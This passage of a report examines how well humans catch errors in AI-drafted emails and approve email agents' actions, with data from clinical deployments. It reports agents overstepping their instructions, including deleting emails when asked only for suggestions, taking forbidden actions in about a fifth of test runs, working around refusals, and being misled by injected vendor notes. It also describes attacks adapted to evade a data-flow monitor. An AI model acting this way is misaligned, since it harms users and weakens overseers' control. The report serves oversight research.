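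AI reviewers also miss errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review the papers. Together the systems found 93 of the errors, and the seven that none of them found were all omissions.

Omissions do not account for most of Biro's result. Fifteen physicians missed the ketoacidosis omission, but at least 13 missed each of the other three errors, including a plainly visible typing error.

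#### Nothing to check against

People defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A reviewer can't tell that a draft's vaccination advice is out of date without knowing the current advice or looking it up. Our customer's reviewer may have only the payment record that led to the model's error.

Review can work very well under other conditions. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often looks out of place, and a clinician who remembers the conversation can tell what it should have been, but a false statement in an AI-written email usually fits the sentences around it.

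#### Fluent writing

Well-written drafts may discourage checking because they sound as if their author knows the subject. People usually give this explanation first for missed errors, but there is little evidence for it. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible and notes that none of the studies it identified had tested it directly. A direct test would put the same false statement in a polished email and a clumsy one, then compare how often reviewers catch it.

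#### Rare faults

Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians in their experiment became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, real reviewers could do worse, because a smaller share of the drafts they see may be faulty. In Biro's experiment 22% of the drafts were faulty, and in Dratsch's 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. In the example mailbox, only 5% of all drafts are faulty, or 13% of those that the routing rule holds.

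Neither team compared common faults with rare ones, so the experiments can't show how quickly the catch rate falls as faults become rarer. A researcher could test this by mixing the same four faulty drafts into batches of 18 and 200. The answer would matter for email because better models will make faults even rarer.

### Practice at finding errors

The best evidence on training comes from students. Fan and Chang (2026), in *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, randomly assigned 744 Chinese undergraduates to four ways of writing reports, and 639 finished. The first group assessed and revised AI-written drafts. The second wrote drafts and revised them after AI feedback. The third wrote drafts and let the AI revise them, then accepted or rejected each change and gave a reason. The fourth worked without AI.

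After four reports, all the students read the same AI-written text of about 1,200 words. The text contained 12 planted errors, including invented sources, faulty logic and conclusions that contradicted the data. Students got credit for an error only if they explained what was wrong with it.

| What students had practised | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|
| Assessing and revising whole AI drafts | 61.2% |
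| Revising their own drafts after AI feedback | 52.5% |
| Accepting or rejecting AI changes | 50.8% |
| Writing without AI | 51.1% |

Practising on whole drafts helped students catch about one extra error in twelve. Fan and Chang adjusted for the correct passages that students marked as wrong, so the gain doesn't come from marking more passages.

The result for students who accepted or rejected changes is the most relevant to approval gates, since many reviewers do similar work all day. These students had to give a reason for every decision, but they were still no better at finding errors in a whole text than students who had never used AI. Reviewers may therefore learn less from working at an approval gate than their managers hope.

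A company also can't assume that people will do the practice themselves. The students who were supposed to assess AI drafts asked the model to make the judgement for them in 28% of their requests. Students who were more inclined to delegate their thinking also caught fewer errors. A support reviewer could do the same by pasting a draft into a chatbot and asking whether it looks right.

The students' satisfaction with their own work was unrelated to how many errors they caught, which is consistent with Biro's survey. Their overall catch rate of 54% is well above the physicians', but the students knew they were looking for errors. They also took the test right after their last practice round, so the gain may fade. The training was also long, with four reports of at least 2,500 words each. A company could try using short emails instead, but it would have to measure the benefit itself.

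### Answering before reading the draft

Another remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Fan and Chang summarise earlier research in which this made participants rely less on bad advice, though they found it tiring and disliked it. Those experiments involved single decisions with a clear right answer, whereas an email reply has several parts and may have more than one acceptable version.

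Chen's experiment gives some reason to doubt that writing a reply first limits a draft's influence. The oncologists had already written their own replies, apparently to the same messages, before they edited the drafts, yet the drafts still had the most influence on the result. Keeping the reviewer's own answer on the screen and asking them to explain any difference might help, but Chen and colleagues didn't test that.

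*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion on diagnoses. Both arrangements beat conventional resources. AI can therefore help in either order, but the trial doesn't settle which order is better for exposing a wrong draft.

A support worker who both writes a reply and reviews a draft spends longer than one who has no AI. In a lighter version, the reviewer would read the customer's email and note the decision and the main facts, such as "refund one charge, account must work by Friday", before opening the draft. Even if that took only half a minute per draft, the two reviewers in the example mailbox would no longer keep up with 300 drafts a day.

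### Explanations, sources and highlights

Explaining to reviewers why the model wrote what it did has had poor results. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. In another study it cites, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors.

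A linked source gives the reviewer something the model didn't write. If people defer more when checking is hard, a link that opens the right payment record should make them defer less, but none of the experiments described here tested this. A link to an incomplete record would also make a wrong reply look better supported than it is. Links are most likely to help when they lead to records the model didn't check, such as the card processor's list of pending transactions.

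Biro and Ratwani suggest highlighting critical parts of a draft, such as medication names, so that physicians know what to verify, but their experiment didn't test this. Highlights would probably have helped reviewers catch the typing error, but software can't highlight a missing warning. Reviewers might also assume that the unhighlighted text is safe. Highlighting claims to which a model assigns low confidence would also miss some errors, because models often assign high confidence to wrong claims.

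A separate AI checker could look for faults instead. In Litvak's test, the best single system found 71 of the 100 errors and the worst found 30. Combining the systems worked better because they tended to miss different errors. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which determine whether such a checker is usable. If false alarms led reviewers to reject 5% of the 260 sound drafts that the routing rule holds each day, they would have to rewrite 13 good replies, which would take 78 minutes at six minutes each.

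Reviewers can also be wrong when they overrule a machine unprompted. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes a study in which people and AI models both extracted hospital quality measures from records. In nearly half of the disagreements, the person was wrong and the AI was right. Extracting data differs from reviewing a reply, but the result suggests that not every correction should be counted as a caught fault.

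### Planted errors as a remedy

Planted faulty drafts can be used to measure how often reviewers catch faults. They might also help reviewers catch more, by making faults less rare and by showing reviewers what they missed. The experiments above used planted errors only to test reviewers, so they can't show whether either effect is real.

To raise the fault rate among held drafts from 13% to the 22% in Biro's experiment, a company would have to plant about 34 faulty drafts a day among the 300 real ones. Reviewing them would take about an hour and 40 minutes, and Biro's physicians missed two thirds of the faults even at that rate. Feedback is more promising than raising the fault rate because it needs only a few examples. A reviewer who learns at the end of the day that they approved a refund to the wrong customer might check the next refund more carefully.

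### A catch rate of one third in the example mailbox

If reviewers read all 1,000 drafts and caught a third of the 50 faulty ones, they would stop about 17 and approve about 33 for sending. If the routing rule held only 300 drafts for review, containing 40 of the faulty ones, and reviewers caught the same share, about 37 faulty emails would go out, 27 with a reviewer's approval and 10 without review.

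This is an illustration, because nobody has measured the catch rate for ordinary support mail. A support worker who handles refunds every day, with the payment record open, might catch far more than a third. One who has to approve a draft every minute might catch far less. Biro's result also depends on four medical errors, two of which concerned urgency, while a billing team would mostly see wrong amounts and unauthorised promises. The other experiments give a wide range of results for the same 50 faults:

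| If reviewers did as well as | Catch rate | Faulty emails still sent |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists given a wrong suggestion | 20% | 40 |
| The physicians in Biro's experiment | 33% | 33 |
| Very experienced radiologists given a wrong suggestion | 46% | 27 |
| Students told to look for errors | 54% | 23 |
| Students who had practised on whole AI drafts | 61% | 19 |

If reviewers catch a third of faulty drafts, a company would probably gain more from better drafts than from better reviewing. Suppose a new model or a better lookup cut the number of faulty drafts from 50 to 25. Even if reviewers became so complacent that they caught none, 25 faulty emails would go out instead of 33. To get the same result from reviewing alone, the company would have to raise the catch rate from 33% to 50%, a bigger gain than Fan and Chang's students made in four rounds of practice.

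## Experiments on approving the actions of email agents

The physicians in Biro's experiment could have found each error by reading the draft and knowing the medicine, but some faulty emails can't be caught this way because the problem lies in what the agent did before it asked to send them. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. A misleading note from a vendor leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, so a person who sees only this request has no obvious reason to refuse.

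A cumulative violation is an action that looks permitted alone but breaks the user's instructions because of earlier steps. It doesn't require a misleading note. Suppose a company lets its agent promise each customer up to $100 in refunds. The agent promises a customer $60 on Monday and drafts another $60 offer to the same customer on Wednesday. The second email looks fine to a reviewer who hasn't seen the first. Approval binding doesn't help, since the customer would receive exactly the message the reviewer approved.

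A reviewer who remembered the restriction could catch the invoice rows by opening the attachment. Opening the attachment would reveal much less if the agent had calculated harmless-looking totals from a file it was told not to use.

### Four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues tested what a reviewer needs to see in such cases. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. After two practice rounds, each person made 12 decisions, for 960 in total. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions and half were legitimate. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and some took as many as 12 steps.

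The first screen gave a short description of the action, like a conventional approval prompt. The second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of the agent's actions. The fourth, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant ones. In the auditor example, it displayed the user's restriction, followed by a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, but the reviewer had to notice the conflict.

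| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The catch rate rose from 45% with the first screen to 76% with the last, and most of the gain came from giving people more information. The evidence that organising the information helps is weaker. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. After adjustment for differences such as task type and workflow length, the unsafe approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The ledger may therefore have made no difference to unsafe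 approvals, although people decided about five seconds faster with it.

Participants were no better at catching violations that depended on a chain of several steps, approving 7 of 30 with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to convey such a chain, and suggest showing the intermediate files instead.

They didn't preregister the analysis (publicly commit to it before collecting the data), and they describe the results as exploratory. The volunteers also weren't risking their jobs or working through a queue.

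The proportion of unsafe requests matters even more for a real mailbox. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and reviewers behave as the volunteers did. With the short description, they would stop four or five unsafe requests and refuse about 80 legitimate ones. With the ledger, they would stop seven or eight and refuse about 140. For each additional unsafe request they stopped, they would refuse roughly 19 more legitimate ones. Real reviewers would probably refuse fewer requests once they learned how rare violations were, but they might also miss more violations.

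The ledger also took 17 seconds longer than the short description. Across the 300 held drafts in the example mailbox, that adds 85 minutes a day, but the two reviewers have only an hour to spare.

### How often agents exceed their instructions

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with Emily asking her agent to suggest which messages in her inbox she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. Although she has lost nothing important, she had asked only for suggestions.

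The researchers collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and developed them into 286 tasks in a simulated environment. They ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort, each in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents took a forbidden action in 19.2% of runs, and more reasoning made almost no difference. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one configuration of GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

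Even among the runs that completed the task, 19.1% included a forbidden action. Checking only whether the auditor got a report would miss those actions.

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. This seems to overstate the risk in ordinary use, because they modelled the tasks on cases where an agent had already overstepped, and they deliberately left the agent able to take the forbidden action. But they counted only the forbidden actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed others. The rate is better suited to comparing agents than to predicting how many of a company's emails will go wrong.

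In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their instructions more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when the environment contained malicious instructions (17.6%). The ordinary pressures could come from the user's own settings, a file, or a message from another person. A company that filtered out every hostile email would still have agents that overstep while trying to be helpful.

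Agents that asked the user something before finishing the task overstepped their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the agent program, the reasoning effort and the type of task. This doesn't show that asking prevents overstepping, since agents may ask more often on tasks where they are less likely to overstep anyway. The simulated user was also an ideal reviewer, because the researchers instructed it to refuse every proposal outside the agent's authority.

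### What people allow

Real people are more permissive. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, first on inbox and calendar tasks and then on an airport trip. Seven went beyond the assigned work, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

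One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, an AI model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the person. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data.

| Arrangement | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Average time spent |
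|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| AI model decides what to ask about | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Own standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least. Their adjusted blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who approved every action (95% interval, 8 to 32). The gap with the AI-reviewed group was smaller and was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

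The rules themselves did little harm. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which returned most decisions to them. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel that the matter was under control, but the experiment can't show this. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the randomised recruitment had ended, so the groups may have differed from the start.

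In the second group, the AI model passed all seven unrequested actions to the person, the best possible result for a routing rule, but people still approved 46% of them.

Some approvals were reasonable, though. In the group that saw everything, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, while only 35% let it read private messages. Nobody had asked for the call, but many travellers would welcome it, just as an email user might welcome an unrequested reminder to a colleague. A support worker has less freedom to accept such extras, because the company sets the limits on refunds and customer data.

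### Faster checking and false confidence

A better summary of the agent's work can speed up review without making it much more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of an agent that browses the web. In the first, 12 employees of a large technology company had the agent calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 finished attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed.

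The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The tasks differed between designs, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that showing reviewers a tidy account of how the agent reached its reply may lead them to accept wrong ones.

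For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added a list of requirements and assumptions to the full record of the agent's actions and linked each item to its evidence. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half with the new screen and half with the original. They took an average of 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer with the new screen and 271 with the old. Overall accuracy hardly changed (77% and 73%). But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new screen and 3.6 with the old.

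With only 12 participants, the intervals are wide. The interval for the increase in false confidence barely excludes zero, and the interval for time saved includes zero.

The researchers wrote the summaries by hand from the agent's own account, so the screen showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. They suspect these ticks added to people's confidence. An email screen with a tick beside "payment record checked" could easily have the same effect. In the double-charge example, the tick would be accurate because the agent did check the record, but the record was incomplete.

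Hossain's ledger gets its facts from a separate monitor instead of the agent. A wrong summary could still mislead the reviewer. The researchers propose testing this next by showing people deliberately faulty summaries.

People catch errors much more reliably when something visibly fails. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants programming tasks with a coding agent that produced correct code, code with a hidden defect, or code that failed a check. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident, sometimes after running generic checks that couldn't have exposed the problem. Email reviewers mostly face the equivalent of hidden defects. For example, a message with the wrong invoice rows is delivered without an error, and the auditor who receives it may not notice the mistake.

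### When to ask

The user could have stopped the auditor's report much earlier, when the agent copied the raw rows. But approving each step is tedious. One participant in *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

Zhou and colleagues therefore calculate where to place a few checks. Their model compares the time needed for a check with the time needed to find a mistake, correct it and redo the later steps. They had 48 people do tasks both with the resulting schedule and with a single check at the end. Of the participants, 81% preferred the checks along the way, and tasks took 13.54% less time with them.

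The schedule minimises time, so it puts checks where work would take a long time to redo after a mistake. The agent can redo the copying of a few invoice rows in a second, but that step matters most for confidentiality. An email system that used this method would also have to account for the harm from sending the wrong data.

Extra checks help only if people read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a technical command but not its effect on the files. An email prompt that reads "send report.csv" also gives the action without its effect.

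Repeated approvals are also a poor reason to stop asking the user. They may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners. The same study notes that agents are designed to look for another way to complete a task after a refusal. If the user refuses to let the agent attach the invoice rows, it may put them in the body of the email, so the refusal has to cover the data as well as the attachment.

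*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends that people oversee changes to the terms of the task instead of approving each action. In the auditor's case, the agent would have to ask, "You said totals only. May I include individual invoices?" Most users could answer that without reading a log. But this approach depends on the agent or another program detecting that the terms have changed.

### Automatic limits on recipients and data

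Software can enforce some limits without asking anyone. A list of permitted recipients would not stop the report, because the auditor is on the list. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) describes information-flow control systems, which label data as private or public and prevent private data from reaching public destinations. Such a system could label the raw invoice rows as private, carry the label over to report.csv, and block the email when the agent tries to send it.

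However, the permitted totals also come from the raw rows, so if everything made from private data stays private, the system blocks the correct report too. Someone has to write a rule that allows totals but not rows, and the software must detect which one the agent has produced.

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files the agent used to create others, then compares the proposed action with the user's instructions. It classifies the action as allowed, as a violation, or as unknown if the record is incomplete. They tested it, without human reviewers, on 120 checkpoints with a violation and 120 legitimate ones. It detected 107 of the violations (89.2%), missed seven, and classified six as unknown. On the legitimate checkpoints, it raised five false alerts and classified two as unknown.

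The monitor found 95% of the violations that were visible in the request itself and 86% of the cumulative ones. When the researchers removed its memory of earlier events, it found only 20% of the cumulative violations. A check that looks at each email separately also lacks this memory.

In another test, with two agents based on small open models, the monitor blocked every action it classified as a violation or unknown.

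| Agent | Unsafe runs without blocking | Unsafe runs with blocking | Legitimate tasks completed, without and with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 6 of 120 (5.0%) | 104 and 100 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58 of 120 (48.3%) | 7 of 120 (5.8%) | 110 and 106 of 120 |

The Llama agent proposed an unsafe action in 58 of its runs, and about one in ten of those proposals got past the monitor. Even with the best screen, the volunteers approved about one in four unsafe requests, and they refused more legitimate ones than the monitor did. The comparison is rough because the scenarios differed, but it favours the monitor.

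The software had good conditions, though, with the user's policy and a complete record of what the agent did. When the researchers hid part of that record, the monitor found only 64% of the cumulative violations, and blocking all the unknowns reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 77%. A company might have a similar gap in its records, since a support agent may draw on a payment system, a customer database and a shared drive when only two of them are logged. Against attacks adapted to the monitor, it found 75% of the cumulative violations, and unsafe runs doubled from 6 to 12.

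An automatic limit may also depend on an AI model's judgement. Yan built a program in which a model sorts an agent's tools by consequence, such as deleting or sending, so that the user's rules can apply to them. In a simulation of "never" rules, the program missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. Sending doubtful cases to a person reduced misses to 11% but increased unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

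Companies can't yet rely on ordinary products to set strong limits on agents. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found none that combined low user effort, formally defined rules and predictable enforcement. They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Most relied on frequent prompts, and the usual alternative was an AI reviewer. Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when they had set that permission to "Needs approval". ChatGPT's agent mode opened Gmail in a remote browser without letting them approve or deny it. Both products may have changed since.

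The different controls catch different emails:

| Proposed email | Recipient list | Data-flow limit | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice rows to the approved auditor | Allows it | Blocks it if the record is complete | Often approves it without the history |
| Totals to the approved auditor | Allows it | Needs a rule that permits totals | Usually approves it |
| Totals to a stranger | Blocks it | Blocks it if the stranger isn't cleared for them | May notice the address |
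| Second $60 refund offer | Allows it | Allows it, unless another rule adds up refunds | Approves it without the history |
| "There was only one charge" | Allows it | Allows it | May catch it with the right records |

Recipient lists and data-flow limits suit restrictions that a company can state exactly, and fatigue doesn't affect them. They can't check whether a reply is true or an unusual refund is fair. A company could let software block clear violations and give reviewers the remaining decisions, along with the relevant history. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the unknown cases and telling them which evidence is missing. In their checkpoint test, this would have required only eight reviews, six of them for real violations.

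The seven violations that the monitor missed are harder to deal with. The ledger gets its facts from the same monitor, so it would probably leave out the connection that made the action forbidden. A reviewer would have to open the attachment or trace the agent's earlier steps to find that connection.

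## What deployed systems show about review in daily work

Clinicians have been reviewing AI drafts in their daily work since 2023. The hospitals' logs show how often clinicians use the drafts, how much they edit them, and whether the drafts save time, but not what share of errors the clinicians catch.

### How a clinician handles a draft

When a patient's message arrives, Epic's software sorts it into one of four categories: general questions, test results, medications or paperwork. Each category has its own prompt, to which the software adds details from the patient's record, such as age and allergies. GPT-4 then drafts a reply. At UC San Diego, drafts took 55 seconds on average on one day in January 2024. If no draft arrived within four minutes, the physician saw the message without one.

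The clinician then starts from the draft or from a blank reply. At the university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, clinicians had to open a draft as a reply before they could send it. This step prevents an accidental click from sending the draft, but a clinician can still open it without reading it.

San Diego's replies also told patients, by default, that the physician had reviewed and edited the automatically generated text. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an example in which the AI's draft already included this sentence. A physician who sent such a draft unread would have falsely claimed to have reviewed and edited it. A support team that wants a similar notice should have the software add it after approval, with wording that matches what the reviewer did.

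### The first deployments

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks in the summer of 2023. The average clinician used 20% of the available drafts. Replies took about 12 seconds longer than in an earlier five-week period, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The 73 clinicians who answered surveys before and after the pilot nevertheless reported less exhaustion and a lower task load, which fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale. Editing a draft may be less tiring than writing one from scratch, even if it takes as long. But the Stanford pilot had no comparison group, and fewer than half the clinicians completed both surveys, so novelty or a quieter month could also explain the changes. The clinicians agreed about as strongly after the pilot as before it that the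 drafts would save time, although the logs for the whole group show no time saved.

The San Diego study had a stronger design. Tai-Seale's team randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians to get AI drafts immediately or three weeks later, and also compared them with 70 colleagues who had no drafts. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts raised reading time by 21.8% (95% interval, 5.2% to 41.0%) and made replies 17.9% longer. Writing time didn't change significantly.

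Median reading time, measured from opening a message to starting a reply, rose from 26 seconds to 31 for the physicians who got drafts immediately. The two complete drafts in the article are 103 and 160 words long and would take about 25 to 40 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. Five extra seconds is too little time to read either one in full, so physicians may have skimmed or ignored many drafts. They may also have done some of the reading after starting the reply, when it counted as writing time.

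The physicians did correct some drafts thoroughly. One draft told a patient with elbow pain that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The physician kept the opening line about the patient's knee, explained that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without an injury, and asked the patient to come in for an examination. Another draft offered to prescribe a higher dose of a medicine, the kind of offer that would be an unauthorised promise in a support mailbox. The physician kept the good wishes for the patient's holiday but replaced the offer with a question about side effects.

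*Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) reports that staff at nine Colorado clinics used 2,596 of 21,323 drafts (12%). Nurses liked the tool much more than physicians did. Eleven of the 12 nurses surveyed said they could reply faster, compared with 20 of 43 physicians and other senior clinicians. Only five of those 43 agreed that drafts rarely needed significant edits.

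Nine of the 12 nurses also said they could deal with more messages without forwarding them. That relieves the physicians, who are the specialists in this workflow, but a nurse with a plausible draft may now answer messages that used to reach someone with more training. English and colleagues didn't check whether the nurses' answers were right.

Afshar, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers* that 27 physicians in Wisconsin used 1,327 of 7,605 drafts (17.5%). Halfway through, the team rewrote the prompts. The share of drafts that physicians marked with a thumbs-down fell from 12.0% to 8.2%, but the share they used also fell, from 20% to 15%. Afshar and colleagues suspect that the physicians had already made up their minds about the drafts. Use rose to 35.8% in a later period, when the hospital added 17 nurses and gave more training.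 Because both changes happened together, their effects can't be separated.

Physicians used 1,327 of the 7,605 Wisconsin drafts and sent 202 of them, about 15%, with minimal or no edits. Those 202 are only 2.6% of all the drafts, but that percentage is a poor measure of how carefully physicians edited because it includes drafts they never used.

### New York and Groningen

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covers 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts overall, and changes to the prompts helped raise use from 12% to 20%. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no response. If the 19.4% refers to messages that someone answered, the professionals started a reply from only about four in every 100 drafts.

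Turnaround was 6.76% shorter when clinicians used AI drafts, or about 20 seconds according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. Clinicians chose which drafts to use and may have picked those for messages that were easy to answer anyway. The researchers estimated that reading both the patient's message and the draft takes 135% longer than reading the message alone, but they couldn't tell whether clinicians had read the drafts they didn't use.

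Reading the drafts could take more time than using them saves. Physicians in San Diego took roughly 25 seconds to read a message without a draft, so by the New York estimate a draft would add about 34 seconds. Of every 100 messages, clinicians answer 20 and use a draft for four, which saves 80 seconds in total. Reading the 16 drafts they reject while answering would take nine minutes, and reading all 96 unused drafts would take 54 minutes. These estimates are rough because they combine figures from two hospitals and treat shorter turnaround as saved work. Still, a company would do well to decide which messages need an answer before having a model draft replies.

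In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) analysed 919 messages that 100 clinicians in Groningen sent over 16 weeks in 2024. Clinicians started 529 of the messages (58%) from a draft, but only 227 of those replies matched at least 10% of the draft, by the team's measure. In the other 302, clinicians may have opened the draft by mistake or changed their minds after reading it.

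The 10% cut-off uses BLEU-1, a score based on matching words. On ROUGE-1, another such score, the 302 drafts that clinicians had supposedly discarded had a median of 0.58, far above the 0.16 for replies written from a blank page. Clinicians may therefore have kept more of these drafts than the main result suggests.

| How the clinician worked | Time before starting the reply | Time writing | Total |
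|---|---|---|---|
| Blank reply | 34 seconds | 88 seconds | 157 seconds |
| Draft, at least 10% kept | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 153 seconds |
| Draft, less than 10% kept | 54 seconds | 100 seconds | 171 seconds |

The columns show medians, so the first two don't add up to the third. Using a draft reduced writing time but increased reading time, and total time didn't differ significantly between blank replies and kept drafts. The hospital had instructed the model not to give medical advice because of European rules on medical devices. This presumably kept some dangerous errors out of the drafts, but it also excluded much of what patients were asking for.

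These deployments mostly used models from 2023. In the comparison by Cao and colleagues, clinicians rated expected editing effort on a four-point scale at 2.4 for Epic's drafts and at 1.4 and 1.5 for drafts from the two newer systems.

### The Dartmouth analysis of 146,000 conversations

In July 2026, Dartmouth researchers presented an analysis of AI drafting based on 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians. Dartmouth announced it as the first large-scale study of a patient portal that uses AI to draft replies, but the paper by Seegmiller and colleagues doesn't measure clinicians using AI drafts in their daily work. The conversations, from 2020 to 2024, were ordinary messages with replies from clinicians. The researchers used about 144,000 of them to train models, and tested drafts on three sets of 300, 100 and 300 messages. The hospital didn't allow the team's models on live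 patient messages.

The team estimated the editing with another AI model, which compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written separately. It looked for the share of the draft that the clinician could keep (precision, P) and the share of the clinician's reply that was already in the draft (recall, R), then combined them:

score = 2PR / (P + R)

A draft scores 1 if it contains everything in the clinician's reply and nothing else. The AI judge agreed with human annotators 96% of the time on which content matched, so the comparison seems sound.

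Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among the commercial models, with an average score of 0.26, which the researchers interpret as 26% less editing. On average, though, 80% of its draft had no match in the clinician's reply, and 57% of the clinician's reply was missing from the draft. The researchers' interpretation assumes that deleting and adding text take equal effort, and it leaves out the time needed to read the draft. In the announcement, Tim Burdick, a physician on the team, guesses that a draft would help substantially only if clinicians had to edit less than 30% of it.

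When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the average score was 0.24, so an expert's reply would have saved a colleague no more editing than the best model's. Support workers who follow the same refund policy would probably agree more closely, so the 26% shouldn't be applied to them.

The team plans to study how long doctors spend editing drafts. Until then, the analysis is better evidence about how drafts differ from clinicians' replies than about what reviewers do.

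### What the logs cannot show

#### Use rates

The percentages from the five deployments aren't directly comparable, because the researchers divided by different things.

| Deployment | Reported use | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 20% | Replies with a draft available, averaged across clinicians |
| Colorado | 12% | All drafts |
| Wisconsin | 17.5%, later 35.8% | All drafts |
| New York | 19.4% | Replies, by TechTarget's account |
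| Groningen | 58% | Replies sent |

Stanford's 20% is an average of clinicians' individual rates, so a clinician who answered three messages counts as much as one who answered 300. Across all replies, clinicians used about 14% of the available drafts.

Use rates also don't show why clinicians left a draft unused. In *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality*, Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025) call use a poor indicator of whether drafts reduce work or improve care. At their hospital in Ohio, two physicians read 201 drafts from a pilot that used GPT-3.5. About a quarter had only strengths, a quarter had only weaknesses, and the rest had both. Of the 139 drafts on general questions, 11 were judged simply wrong by at least one physician.

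This kind of reading gives a count of faults, but the faults were in drafts from a pilot, not in replies that patients received. Two of the six clinicians who volunteered for the pilot dropped out early, and the other four all voted against adopting the tool. They said that reviewing and editing the drafts added to their mental load, the opposite of what Stanford's clinicians reported.

#### Edit distance

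The Wisconsin team measured editing with the Damerau-Levenshtein distance, which counts the characters a person would have to insert, delete, replace or swap with a neighbour to turn the draft into the final text. The team converted the distance into a similarity score between 0 and 1. It classed replies scoring 0.975 or above as nearly identical to the draft, and those scoring below about 0.667 as different.

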